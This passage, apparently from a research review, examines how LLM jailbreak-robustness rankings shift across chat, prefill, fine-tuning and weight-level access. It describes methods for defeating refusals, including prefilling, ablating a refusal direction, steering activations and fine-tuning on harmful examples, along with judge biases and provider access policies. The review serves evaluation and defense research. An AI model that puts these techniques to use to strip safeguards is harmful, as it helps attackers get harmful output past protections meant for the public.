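Qwen3-Next Thinking's first place under prefill also depends on requiring both judges to agree. Its rate is 32.4% under that rule, but 87.7% by GPT-OSS-Safeguard alone and 97.2% by Qwen3Guard alone. By either judge alone, GLM-4.7 is the safest of the six models. The rule gives a cautious minimum for each model, as intended, but that minimum can be close to the true rate for one model and far below it for another.

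Two judges can also reach similar totals while disagreeing about individual answers. Over all 115 attempts on GLM-4.7, one judge found a harmful answer to 51 of the 179 requests and the other to 52, but they accepted the same answer as harmful for only 29 requests.

Part of the explanation is that the judges measure different things. GPT-OSS-Safeguard rates how much an answer would help an attacker, while Qwen3Guard only labels it harmful or not. Qwen3Guard may also be systematically misjudging Qwen3-Next Instruct. It flagged the model on 125 requests in a single group of five attempts and on the same number over all 115 attempts. If the model gave harmful answers only occasionally, more attempts would usually add new requests to the count, so the judge may instead be flagging some standard type of answer. When the researchers read a sample of the results themselves, they found a small number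 of errors in both directions, which they thought would not affect the overall trends. Counting errors separately for each model would better show whether Qwen3Guard misjudges Qwen3-Next Instruct.

Chouldechova and colleagues show why the count has to be separate. Let α be the true success rate. Let TPR be the share of truly harmful answers that the judge flags, and FPR the share of harmless answers that it flags by mistake. The expected measured rate is then

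TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

In their example, two models both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each, but the measured rates are 46% and 60%. This happens if the judge catches 76% of the first model's harmful answers and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless ones, but catches 90% of the second model's harmful answers and wrongly flags 30% of its harmless ones.

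The formula also shows how a judge's errors can create a reversal. In a chat test most answers are refusals, so α is small and the measured rate depends heavily on FPR. Under a strong attack α is large and TPR matters more. Suppose model A's true rate of harmful answers is 2% in chat and 80% under the strong attack, while model B's is 4% and 90%. The judge flags 90% of harmful answers from both models, but it also flags 6% of A's harmless answers and 1% of B's. In chat, the measured rate is 7.7% for A and 4.6% for B, so B looks safer. Under the strong attack it is 73% for A and 81% for B, so the measured ranking reverses even though A is safer in both tests.

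Changing the judge has reversed the order of real models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an attack that succeeded on 24% of requests for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet when scored by a rule-based judge, but on 64% and 36% when scored by a ChatGPT judge. Hong and colleagues found that even the same judge can score identical answers differently when given a different description of the harmful behaviour.

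### Ceilings and floors

When FAR.AI's researchers pooled all 23 prefill strategies, five of the six models had ClearHarm rates between 96.1% and 100%. That is a difference of seven requests, since GPT-OSS-120B and Kimi-K2-Thinking answered all 179 and GLM-4.7 answered 172.

A significance test doesn't show whether this difference matters in practice. If two models were equally robust, a split of seven refusals to none would occur only about 1.5% of the time, so GLM-4.7 is probably a little more robust than the two models at 100%. But an attacker with these prefills gets an answer to almost every request from all three, so choosing GLM-4.7 for its 3.9-point advantage would achieve very little. A reversal that depends on this advantage is better described as a collapse.

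The simple formula for the standard error also fails at 0% and 100%, where it gives zero, as if the result were certain. If an event never occurs in n trials, its true rate is probably below roughly 3/n. For a model that answered all 179 requests, the true success rate could therefore be as low as about 98%.

Floor effects, where success rates are close to zero, are more dangerous than ceiling effects because low rates look reassuring. GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-Next Thinking each gave one harmful answer to ClearHarm's 179 plain requests. That result is compatible with a true rate anywhere between roughly 0.01% and 3% for each model, so the tie is weak evidence that they are equally safe in chat. On the larger StrongREJECT set, GPT-OSS-120B gave 1 harmful answer and Qwen3-Next Thinking gave 13.

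When attack success rates are all near 100%, a tester can often separate the models by limiting the attacker. With one strategy at a time, success rates against the same six models range from 32.4% to 96.1%. The weaker attack is more informative, provided it still resembles one the buyer expects to face.

### Lost ability

*TamperBench* excluded tampered models that had lost more than 10% of their original score on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro. When it lifted that limit, the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B after full fine-tuning on harmful examples scored 18% on the test, down from 59%. This version complied with harmful requests, but its answers were probably much less useful.

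The choice of limit can affect the ranking. When Hossain and colleagues relaxed it from 10% to 20%, the harmfulness scores of Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B rose especially sharply. A looser limit would therefore make these two models look worse relative to the others. Whether a version meets the limit is also slightly uncertain, because they used only 560 of the test's questions. Each test score has a standard error of about two points, and the permitted loss for an 8B Llama model is about four and a half points. A search that keeps the most harmful version within the limit will sometimes keep one that passed by chance.

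The same check matters for GPT-OSS-120B, whose high prefill rate depends on skipping its reasoning. With the general prefill strategies, this reduces its mathematics performance so much that nearly all of them would fail a 10% limit. FAR.AI's researchers argue that harmful requests often need facts more than reasoning, which is plausible for the simple requests they used. Their tailored prefill worked about as often and would stay within the limit, so GPT-OSS-120B's weakness is real, though using a tailored prefill reintroduces the problem of unequal effort. The researchers ran the ability tests only on GPT-OSS-120B and the two Qwen3-Next models, not on GLM-4.7.

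In chat tests, low ability can make a model look robust. Hong and colleagues tested six models accessed through commercial services and five small open-weight models that they ran themselves. Many chat attacks disguise a request, for example in code, which the model has to decode. These attacks turned safe answers into harmful ones at similar rates in the two groups, 20.4% for the commercial models and 21.2% for the small ones. But in 20.3% of cases, a small model answered the plain request harmfully and failed to do so after an attack rewrote it, compared with only 4.2% for the commercial models.

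The attacks raised the average success rate by about 16 points against the commercial models and by about 1 point against the small models. Small models may resist disguised requests because they fail to decode them, so the averages alone could make them look almost immune. A prefill usually requires no such decoding, so a small model could do well against disguised requests and badly against prefills. Its ranking relative to a larger model would then appear to reverse because it hadn't understood the first test.

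### The system prompt and other settings

Most deployed models run with a system prompt, which is instructions that the operator places before the conversation. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, tested whether ordinary system prompts affect jailbreaks. They prepared each attack against a model in its default setup, then sent it unchanged to the same model with a system prompt that gave it a personality, such as conscientious or agreeable. None of these prompts mentioned safety.

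One attack's success rate against Llama-2-7B rose from 2% to 58% on 50 requests when the system prompt described a conscientious personality. Without a jailbreak, the success rate was zero for every model and prompt. In 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one personality made the attack more successful than in the default setup. Other personalities made attacks less successful. A different attack's success rate against Llama-3.1-8B, for example, fell from 54% to as little as 2%.

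Changing the system prompt can reverse the ranking of two models even when the attacker's access stays the same. In the default setup, Llama-2-7B is safer than the larger Llama-2-13B, with rates of 2% and 14%. With the conscientious personality prompt, Llama-2-7B rises to 58% while Llama-2-13B stays at 14%, so the larger model is safer. Both gaps are larger than two standard errors, even with only 50 requests. Each personality prompt reverses only one or two of the 21 pairs, but five of the seven models were already above 85% and had little room to move.

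The exact wording of the prompt also matters. For Llama-2-13B, the original agreeable prompt lowered the success rate from 14% to 6%, while ten paraphrases averaged 18.4%. The models are old and small, and Park and colleagues acknowledge that five personalities are not a representative sample of how companies use system prompts. Still, the experiment is a good reason to distrust comparisons that take chat results from a company's finished product and prefill results from a bare copy of the model.

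Numerical precision can also differ. To save memory, FAR.AI's researchers stored GLM-4.7's weights with 8 bits per number and those of Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 with 4, while most models in the study used 16. Each model kept the same precision in both conditions, so precision alone is unlikely to explain the reversals, but the results describe the models as stored at these precisions.

### Unequal attempts and effort

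Chouldechova and colleagues found that a comparison of two attacks on Llama 2-13B had allowed them unequal numbers of attempts. The attack with a reported success rate of 89% sampled 392 answers per request and kept the one that scored highest, while the attack with a reported rate of 31% produced a single answer. In their own test, they sent each plain request to Llama 2-7B 50 times, with the model's word choice set to be very random, and succeeded on 83% of the requests. This is close to the 88% reported for the best jailbreak in an earlier study, though the two studies used different judges.

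The same problem arises between models, and giving every model the same number of attempts doesn't remove it entirely. Suppose model A has a 2% chance of answering any harmful request on each attempt, while model B always answers the same 10% of harmful requests and never answers the others. After one attempt per request, the attack success rate is 2% for A and 10% for B. After 50 attempts, it is 64% for A and still 10% for B. The ranking reverses even though the attacker's access hasn't changed. In a study that allows one attempt in chat and many with prefill, this could easily look like an effect of access.

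Real models differ in how much their rates rise with more attempts. When FAR.AI's researchers counted all 115 plain attempts instead of the best group of five, DeepSeek-R1's rate on ClearHarm rose from 53.6% to 83.2%, while GLM-4.7's rose only from 15.6% to 16.2%. With five attempts, the largest Llama 3.1 model was 17 points safer than Qwen3-1.7B, one of the smallest models in the study. With 115 attempts, it was 7 points less safe, at 67.0% compared with Qwen's 60.3%. The 7-point gap is within sampling error, so this may not be a true reversal, but the extra attempts certainly erased Llama's large lead.

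Effort is harder to measure than the number of attempts. Hossain and colleagues addressed this in fine-tuning by searching separately for good settings for each model. The equivalent for prefills would be to spend the same number of hours tailoring a prefill to each model in the table.

### A checklist for a fair comparison

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend defining what a test measures, choosing rates that can be compared, checking the requests and reporting the judge's errors for each model. For a comparison across access tiers, that becomes:

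- Before testing, write down which requests the ranking is meant to cover, what counts as harmful help, what the attacker can do at each tier, and how many attempts the attacker gets.
- Read the requests and remove any that a model could answer without doing harm. Use the same ones at every tier.
- Attack the models at the weaker tier too, instead of sending only plain requests.
- Give every model the same number of attempts at both tiers, and the same amount of tuning. If one model gets a tailored attack, write one for each of the others.
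- Choose the best attack on one part of the requests and report its success rate on the rest.
- Keep the system prompt, reasoning mode, numerical precision and sampling settings the same across tiers, then repeat the test with a few other ordinary system prompts.
- Publish each judge's results separately. Have people label a sample of answers from every model at every tier, including apparent refusals, and report how often the judge was wrong about each model.
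- Test general ability after each attack, with a limit on the permitted loss that was fixed in advance. In chat tests, check that the model understood the disguised request.
- If nearly all the rates are above 95% or below 5%, report that the test could not separate the models. Change the attacker's budget or use more requests before ranking them.
- Call a pair reversed only if the gap exceeds two standard errors at both tiers, and repeat the comparison on a second set of requests before relying on it.

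## Predicting from the safeguard which models will change places

Every safeguard depends on something a chat user doesn't control, such as the first words of the answer, the model's activations or a filter on the provider's servers. The safeguard should fail at the tier where the attacker gains control of that thing. If so, someone who knows what protects two models can reasonably guess, before anyone attacks them, whether they will change places in the ranking.

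### Refusal in the first few words

Refusal training mostly changes how an answer begins. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) call this shallow safety alignment in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. In the extreme case, training makes the first token of every harmful answer impossible and leaves everything after it unchanged. Such a model is perfectly safe in chat but becomes harmful as soon as an attacker supplies that token.

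To see how deep the training goes, they took harmful answers to 330 requests. At each token position k, they compared the next-token probabilities of a safety-trained model with those of its base model. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence

D_k = Σ P_trained(y) × log [P_trained(y) / P_base(y)]

where the sum runs over every possible next token y, given the request and the harmful answer so far. It is zero when the two models agree. For Llama 2-7B and Gemma-7B, it was much larger at the first few tokens than later on.

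Qi and colleagues then tested whether starting an answer with a refusal is enough to make it safe. The Llama 2-7B base model, which has no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When they began its answers with a few words of refusal, the rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the words. Since even a base model can finish a refusal, safety training only has to teach a model to start one.

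Ordinary training also does little to extend the safeguard past the start of an answer. People who write example answers don't write ones that start out harmful and then refuse. When developers score the model's own answers instead, the model so rarely begins a harmful one that the scores provide almost no information about what would follow.

The best evidence that depth matters comes from Qi and colleagues, who deepened the safeguard by training Llama 2-7B on responses that start out harmful and then turn into refusals. The success rate of five-token prefills fell from 42.1% to 2.8%, and that of 40-token prefills from 57.0% to 4.5%. The success rate of an attack that adds an optimised string to the user's message also fell, from 36.5% to 18.4%. But the model was still vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful examples.

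Fine-tuning attacks the same weak point. Six training steps raised the original model's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%, and the probabilities of the first few tokens changed most. When the researchers limited how far the first five tokens could move during training, a full attack succeeded on 4.6% of requests instead of 88.9%. A provider could build this limit into its fine-tuning service, but someone training their own copy would leave it out.

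*ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still described refusal in current models as shallow. Its method has the model assess the request before deciding whether to answer, which spreads the effect of training over the assessment. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a training method that suppresses harmful text 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method between tokens 20 and 100, and also improves resistance to prefills. Models may not need to learn anything new about harm to gain this resistance, because *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that activations still separate harmful from harmless answers deep into the text, most clearly when researchers reinsert the tokens that normally open the model's turn.

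### Refusal carried by one internal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied how 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters represent refusal internally. They averaged each model's activations over harmful requests and over harmless ones, then subtracted one average from the other to get a direction in activation space.

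Removing this direction made the models answer most harmful requests. Adding it made them refuse harmless ones, including a question about the benefits of yoga. Together, these results are strong evidence that the direction controls refusal and doesn't merely accompany it. Editing the weights can have exactly the same effect as removing the direction from the activations, and it requires no harmful examples. An attacker with only chat or prefill access can't make this edit.

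Their results for Llama 2 and first-generation Qwen show how this can change a ranking. The chat attack is again PAIR.

| Model | PAIR (chat) | Edited, default system prompt | Edited, no system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B | 7.5% | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama 2-13B | 15.0% | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama 2-70B | 7.5% | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen-7B | 58.0% | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen-14B | 51.5% | 84.3% | 74.8% |
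| Qwen-72B | 54.5% | 78.0% | 79.2% |

In chat, Llama 2-7B is at least 44 points safer than any of the Qwen models. After editing and without a system prompt, that lead collapses, and Llama 2-7B is slightly less safe than all three, though the differences of at most about 5 points are within sampling error. The two larger Llama models remain 12 to 18 points safer than the Qwen models.

The collapse was due partly to removing the system prompt. The chat tests used each model's default system prompt, and the edited Llama models were still fairly robust when the researchers kept it. Anyone running their own copy can drop the prompt, so the last column is the right one for an attacker with the weights. But the table has no chat results for models without a system prompt, so it doesn't show how much of Llama's original lead came from the prompt.

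Later work suggests that the single direction is a simplification. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found distinct directions for 11 kinds of refusal, although steering along any of them led to a similar trade-off between refusing too little and too much. Removing a direction (ablation) left several components of refusal in place. *Minionese* (2026) describes two findings from 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can control refusal, and Zhao and colleagues found that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal. A jailbroken model may therefore still represent a request as harmful while answering it.

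A single edit could therefore leave more refusal in one model than in another, and a ranking after one edit may not hold after several. Kuo and colleagues also explain that defences against fine-tuning can miss this attack altogether, because the ones they tested rest on the assumption that an attacker has to train harmful behaviour into the model, whereas editing only removes something.

### Refusal reached by reasoning

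A model that reasons before it answers can decide to refuse at any point in its reasoning. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025), Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi had four open-weight models generate five pieces of reasoning for each of 1,946 requests, and five answers from each piece. In all four models, answers that followed the same reasoning agreed much more closely on whether to refuse than the full set of answers to the same request. The reasoning therefore affects the decision, so an attacker who can write or skip it could use that access to get around a refusal.

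They then looked at requests for which the reasoning largely determined the outcome, and had two of the models continue from longer and longer portions of it. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the first sentence of reasoning often determined the outcome. For one request, two opening sentences with nearly the same meaning led to average StrongREJECT scores of 0.98 and 0.00. In GPT-OSS-20B, the decision formed more gradually. This may be because OpenAI had trained GPT-OSS-20B to reason about written safety policies, while the DeepSeek model had learned to imitate a larger model's reasoning, although the models also differ in size.

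If a model decides gradually whether to refuse, an attacker should find it harder to override that decision by writing the first sentence of its output. The larger GPT-OSS-120B fitted this pattern in FAR.AI's prefill study. It resisted prefills in its reasoning far better than prefills that skipped the reasoning.

In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) measured how much a refusal depends on the model's activations and how much on the text of its reasoning. They took 100 harmful requests that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B always refused and steered the model's activations away from refusal.

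| Activations | Reasoning | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Steered | Original reasoning, kept fixed | 39% |
| Steered | None | 70% |
| Steered | Written afresh during steering | 94% |
| Normal | Text written during earlier steering | 48% |

The original reasoning protected the model against steering, but an attacker with the weights has no reason to keep that reasoning. The result in the last row required no change to the activations, so an attacker with prefill access could do the same with suitable text. These results come from one fairly small model.

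Removing the refusal direction also worked on all four reasoning models that Yamaguchi and colleagues tested, though less reliably than on models that don't reason. It typically lowered their scores on reasoning tests by 5% to 30%. A comparison that allows a loss of only 10%, as TamperBench does, would exclude some of these attacks and make reasoning models look more robust.

### Filters and missing knowledge

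A filter that the provider runs outside the model can catch harmful text however the attacker elicited it, including by prefilling or fine-tuning the model. It offers no protection when the attacker runs a private copy of the model. Both points follow from where the filter runs and can be established without an experiment.

A chat ranking of commercial services therefore ranks models and filters together. If the top model's weights leaked, its lead could disappear without any change to the model. Outsiders usually can't tell how much of that lead comes from the filter.

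Of these safeguards, only missing knowledge doesn't rely on stopping the model from using what it has learned. Removing refusals can't restore facts that were never in the weights, so prefills and refusal edits should gain little on the filtered subject, though this is an inference from how filtering works. The attacker has to supply the knowledge, either in the prompt or through fine-tuning, as the *Deep Ignorance* experiments showed. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) warns that even thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Unlearning offers less protection, since most unlearned models still hold much of the knowledge in a form that brief training can recover.

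### Safeguards against tiers

The table puts these results together. Weight-level access here means that the attacker runs a private copy, and so can also fine-tune it.

| Safeguard | Chat-only access | Prefill | Fine-tuning through a provider | Weight-level access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal in the first words | Stops most plain requests, fewer jailbreaks | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Refusal trained deeper into the answer | Stops more jailbreaks | Mostly holds against simple prefills | Fails against harmful examples | Fails |
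| Refusal reached by reasoning | Stops most plain requests, fewer jailbreaks | Depends on whether the attacker can write or skip the reasoning | Probably fails | Fails, sometimes with a loss of ability |
| Filter outside the model | Works, if imperfectly | Works while the provider runs it | Works while the provider runs it | Gone |
| Knowledge never learned | Holds until the prompt supplies the knowledge | Probably the same | Slows the attacker | Slows the attacker |

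If two models rely on the same safeguard and the next tier of access lets an attacker remove it, a collapse is the most likely outcome. A reversal is more likely when the model that leads in chat depends on a safeguard that the next tier lets an attacker defeat, and the other model doesn't. Circuit breaking and data filtering fit this pattern, as does GPT-OSS-120B, which loses its lead once an attacker can skip its reasoning.

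The type of safeguard doesn't fully predict which models will change places, though. Qwen3-Next Thinking and Kimi-K2-Thinking both reason before they answer, but general prefills worked far more often on Kimi. The table helps identify which comparisons need retesting, but it can't replace the tests.

### Two fine-tuning attacks that work differently

Even within one tier, attacks can damage different parts of a safeguard. *No Two Devils Alike* (Leong, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of fine-tuning Llama 2-7B. One used harmful requests with compliant answers, and the other taught the model a new identity. Both raised the average harmfulness of its answers from about 1 to about 4.5 on a five-point scale, so these scores alone would not distinguish the two attacks.

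The researchers divided refusal into recognising a harmful request, starting to refuse, and completing the refusal. To test recognition, they trained simple classifiers, called probes, to separate harmful from harmless requests using the activations at each layer. In the original model, the probes worked well from about the 14th layer on. Their accuracy dropped sharply beyond the 19th layer after the attack with harmful examples, but hardly changed after the identity attack.

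Both attacks made refusing words less likely at the start of an answer, but the harmful examples lowered those words' scores almost twice as much as the identity attack did. When the researchers started an answer with a refusal, both attacked models often failed to complete it and wrote something unsafe, and the model with the new identity did so more often.

A defence that preserves recognition might therefore stop one attack and not the other, so two defended models could change places even if the attacker's access stayed the same. The finding also complicates the shallow account, because the attacked models failed even when their answers began with a refusal. Still, limiting how much the first tokens could change blocked most attacks of both types in Qi and colleagues' experiments. Perhaps this limit also reduces the damage later in the answer, but neither study tested that.

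### Is robustness one general quality?

The opposing view is that some models are harder to break, whatever the attack. If that were true, a chat ranking would be a good guide to every tier.

Chat results give it some support. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) ran 30 attacks on 10 models, and every attack succeeded against GPT-3.5 Turbo at least 50% of the time. Stronger models resisted some attacks almost completely but failed badly against others. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) also found that the most effective attack differed between Anthropic's models.

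Che and colleagues tested the idea across tiers. They built a table with 65 unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct as rows and their 11 attacks as columns. Each cell showed how much the attack increased that version's WMDP-Bio accuracy. They gave more weight to versions with higher unlearning scores, then used principal component analysis, which summarizes the variation in a table with a few underlying patterns. Three components explained 89% of the variation.

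With three components, the gain of attack j against model i is approximately

gain_ij ≈ m_j + s_i1 w_j1 + s_i2 w_j2 + s_i3 w_j3

Here m_j is the attack's average gain, s_i1 is the model's score on the first component, and w_j1 is how strongly that component affects the attack. The other terms work the same way.

If the first component explained all the variation, the gap between models A and B under attack j would be (s_A1 − s_B1) × w_j1. When w_j1 is positive for every attack, the gap has the same sign under every attack, so the model that gains less under one attack gains less under all of them. Only variation that the component doesn't explain could reverse their order, and this mostly happens when the two models are already close.

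A second component removes this restriction. Suppose A scores 1 point higher than B on the first component and 2 points higher on the second. A chat attack with weights of 1 and −1 gives a gap of 1 − 2 = −1, so A looks safer. A fine-tuning attack with weights of 1 and 1 gives a gap of 1 + 2 = 3, so B looks safer.

In the actual results, the first component appeared to separate the two adversarial fine-tuning attacks from the other nine, which is roughly where reversals between chat and fine-tuning rankings would come from. Attacks that changed activations, removed weights or fine-tuned on harmless text tended to succeed on the same models as the input attacks, so some forms of tampering change a chat ranking more than others.

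The analysis can't show how unrelated models such as GPT-OSS and Qwen would compare, because all 65 versions descend from one model. The researchers centred each attack's results but didn't put them on a common scale, so the attacks whose gains vary most have the most influence. This may be partly why fine-tuning dominates the first component. The analysis also uses gains, whereas a ranking by final accuracy depends on each model's starting accuracy too. Three components explained 96% of the variation in jailbreak success across nine refusal-trained models, but with only nine models, eight components would always explain all of it.

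Fine-tuning was more useful as an upper bound on the success of chat attacks. The better of the two adversarial fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best input attack in 64 of the 65 versions, and at least as well as private attacks from the UK AI Security Institute in 60. A model that resists fine-tuning is therefore unlikely to have a large hidden weakness to chat attacks, but the bound doesn't show how the models that fail to resist fine-tuning rank against chat attacks.

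Some differences between models have little to do with the choice of safeguard. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave the same safety training to 75 base models with 1 billion parameters, producing two models from each base. They measured how often every model failed to refuse each of about 3,200 jailbreak prompts. Two models from the same base were weak against almost the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.98 between their failure rates. The correlation was 0.81 when the bases came from separate training runs on the same data, and 0.78 when the bases were trained on different data.

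When two models' bases came from separate training runs on the same data, the best of 91 jailbreak templates for one model was also the best for the other only 27% of the time. A tester who uses a single template could therefore reverse the ranking of two models that had the same data and the same safety training. The high correlations partly reflect prompts that are easy or hard for every model, so they aren't evidence of a general quality in the models.

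### Interventions and correlations

The experiments that deepened refusal, removed a direction or replaced the reasoning each changed one thing and found that the model's behaviour changed, so they support causal claims about the models tested. Che and colleagues' components summarise correlations. They suggest that different attacks exploit related mechanisms, but two attacks can succeed on the same models for unrelated reasons. They cite Leong and colleagues' work as a reason for caution. That work provides mixed evidence about causes, because its probes show what information survives an attack, not whether the model uses it.

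Park and colleagues used Llama 2-13B's activations just before it answered to find an axis separating successful jailbreaks from failed ones. Across the default setup and five personality prompts, the average position on this axis predicted the attack success rate well, with a correlation of 0.94. With role prompts that ordinary users had written, the correlation was 0.61. Park and colleagues say these results don't establish that the axis plays a causal role.

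To test the table directly, researchers would add each safeguard separately to copies of one base model, then attack every version at every tier with the same requests and effort. *Deep Ignorance* came closest by comparing filtering training data with circuit breaking, but it didn't include refusal through reasoning or filters outside the model.

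## Choosing the access tier that a comparison needs

Even if anyone with a model's weights could edit out its refusals, those refusals still protect the public while only the company has the weights. The attacks that belong in a comparison therefore depend on how people get access to each model.

### What each kind of release lets an attacker do

The table matches five situations to the access tiers. An API is the interface that customers' programs use to send requests to a model.

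| How people get the model | What an attacker can do | Provider's outside filter |
|---|---|---|
| Chat-only product | Chat | Running |
| API that accepts prefills | Chat and prefill | Running |
| Fine-tuning service | Chat, and fine-tune on examples that pass the provider's checks; prefill only if the service also accepts it | Running, if the provider applies it to fine-tuned models |
| Open-weight release | Everything | Absent from private copies |
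| Stolen weights | Everything, for the thief and anyone the thief shares them with | Absent |

Even within the chat tier, an API gives an attacker slightly more control than a chatbot does. API customers usually write the system prompt, which can make an attack much more or less successful. Some services also let customers make the model's word choice more random, which helps an attacker who repeats the same request many times. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, the service ignores any such setting for that model.

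### What providers currently allow

Prefill access to closed models is shrinking. Anthropic rejects prefills for Claude 4.6 and later models, and Google Cloud returns an error if a request to Gemini 3.6 Flash ends with the model's turn. Huawei's prefills had high success rates against two Gemini 3 models, but customers may therefore be unable to use them on a newer Gemini model. DeepSeek still accepts prefills through its beta feature.

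The attacker's control over the model's reasoning also matters, since GPT-OSS-120B was far easier to attack when the attacker could skip the reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Claude API errors*, customers can't switch off reasoning in Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5 and several other models. The API also returns an error if a customer edits the reasoning in the model's latest message. Customers can switch off reasoning in Claude Haiku 5.5, so a fair test of that model should include both settings.

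Google is expanding access to fine-tuning while another company is withdrawing it. On November 20, 2026, Google made fine-tuning on example answers generally available for Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026). The announcement doesn't mention the Gemini 4 models that Google was releasing the same month. Google also fine-tunes open-weight models such as Llama 3.1 for its customers, according to Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models*.

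OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform. A customer complained in the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* that only variants of GPT-4.1 could be fine-tuned on example answers. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, existing fine-tuned models will keep working after the closure, so anyone who has already trained the refusals out of a model could keep using it until OpenAI retires the base model or notices the misuse.

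Access can also differ between customers of the same company. Claude Mythos 5.2 has the same capabilities as Claude Fable 5.2, but Anthropic limits it to organisations it has verified (*Claude Platform release notes*, 2026). Google Cloud reserves a "cyber-permissive" version of Gemini 4 Neon for approved defensive security work. A claim about "Gemini 4 Neon" should therefore identify the version and who can use it.

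### The case for testing only the access people have

Suppose two companies each offer a closed model through a chat product. Attackers succeed on 4% of harmful requests with model A and 12% with model B. When the companies' own staff attack the models by fine-tuning them, the rates rise to 95% for A and 60% for B. A customer choosing between the two products can reasonably ignore the fine-tuning results, because no user can fine-tune either model.

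Marking A down for its 95% would also ignore the value of restricting access. Keeping the weights private and refusing prefills are themselves safeguards, and a company that adopts them should get credit for the attacks they prevent.

The test should also include the provider's filters, because ordinary customers can't use the model without them. According to Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*, Fable 5.1 runs with safety classifiers (filters that sort requests into categories) that can decline a request. A customer can arrange for another model to answer the declined requests. A tester should therefore leave the classifiers on and record which model produced each answer.

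Providers can also watch for misuse over time, which attack success rates rarely account for. Google Cloud lets companies that resell its models attach an anonymous label to each end user, so that Google can trace violations to one person without acting against the whole project. An attacker who needs 100 attempts might lose the account before finishing, whereas nobody monitors a private copy of an open-weight model, so attempts there are limited only by computing time.

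### The case for going further

After testing a model through chat, a provider may open a fine-tuning service or publish the weights, and the chat result would then cover only part of what attackers can do. But the provider decides when to widen access and can run the missing tests first. Future access is therefore a stronger reason to test again before the change than to rank today's products by attacks that nobody can carry out yet.

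Theft gives no such warning, and a company can't recall a copy once it has spread. How much this should count depends on how likely theft is. Suppose that each company has the same probability q of losing its weights, and that a stolen copy is as dangerous as its fine-tuning rate. On this crude measure, A is the safer choice if

4(1 − q) + 95q < 12(1 − q) + 60q

which holds while q is below about 19%. The sum leaves out a great deal. A stolen copy might reach only a few people, for example, but those could be the most capable attackers. It does show that two people can accept every measurement and still disagree about which model is safer, because they disagree about the security of the weights. Attack experiments can't settle that.

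The remaining argument applies even if the developer never releases the weights. Casper and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors who can only send messages to a model will miss weaknesses. With access to the weights and activations, auditors can run stronger attacks, fine-tune the model and study how it works inside. Casper and colleagues also ask for information about how the company trained and deployed the model. Giving outsiders this much access creates a risk of leaks, so they propose technical, physical and legal protections. They also ask auditors to disclose what access they had, a recommendation that readers can accept even if they reject the others.

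Che and colleagues compare tampering tests to designing a building for several times the load it will carry. The analogy works well for deciding whether a single model is safe enough, since a model that withstands fine-tuning has a large margin against chat attacks. It is less useful for ranking models, because nearly all of them now fail tampering tests.

### What fine-tuning reveals about chat attacks

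Someone with a model's weights can also chat with it. If C is the highest success rate that any chat attack could reach and W the highest that any attack using the weights could reach, then

C ≤ W

Nobody can measure C or W, because nobody can try every attack. Testers measure c and w, the success rates of the best chat and fine-tuning attacks they have tried, and know only that c ≤ C and w ≤ W. C can still be greater than w, because a good chat attack can beat a mediocre fine-tuning attack. Testers therefore need experiments to find out whether a measured fine-tuning rate works as a ceiling on chat attacks.

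The best evidence so far comes from Che and colleagues, who compared fine-tuning with input attacks on 65 unlearned Llama models. Fine-tuning matched or beat the best input attack on 64 of the models, and the UK AI Security Institute's private attack on 60. The second comparison is the fairer test because a ceiling is meant to cover attacks that the tester doesn't know about, and the researchers outside the institute couldn't see its attack.

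Fine-tuning also took much less compute than some of the input attacks, one of which needed between 5,120 and 25,600 passes through the model to find a string that worked.

The 65 versions provide less evidence than 65 independent models would, though, because most are snapshots from the same eight training runs. The ceiling was also less reliable for refusal. When the researchers attacked nine versions of the same Llama model with different refusal training, fine-tuning did at least as well as the best of the five input attacks on eight of them. The exception was a version trained to comply with everything.

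But fine-tuning did not generally do better than Cascade, a commercial attack from Haize Labs that works over several turns of conversation. On these models, a tester who treated fine-tuning's success rate as an upper bound would have underestimated how often a skilled conversational attack can succeed. Using the conversational attack on the fine-tuned model would give a safer upper bound, since anyone who has the weights can combine the two.

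Tampering results can be used for prediction as well as for setting a ceiling. Che and colleagues fitted linear regressions that estimate the success of the worst input attack on a model from the success of a few other attacks. They tested each regression on models from an unlearning method that was left out of the fitting. With four attacks as predictors, the best combination of input attacks reached a correlation of r = 0.77, and the best combination reached 0.83 when tampering attacks could be included. If these are ordinary correlations, the share of variation explained rose from 59% to 69%.

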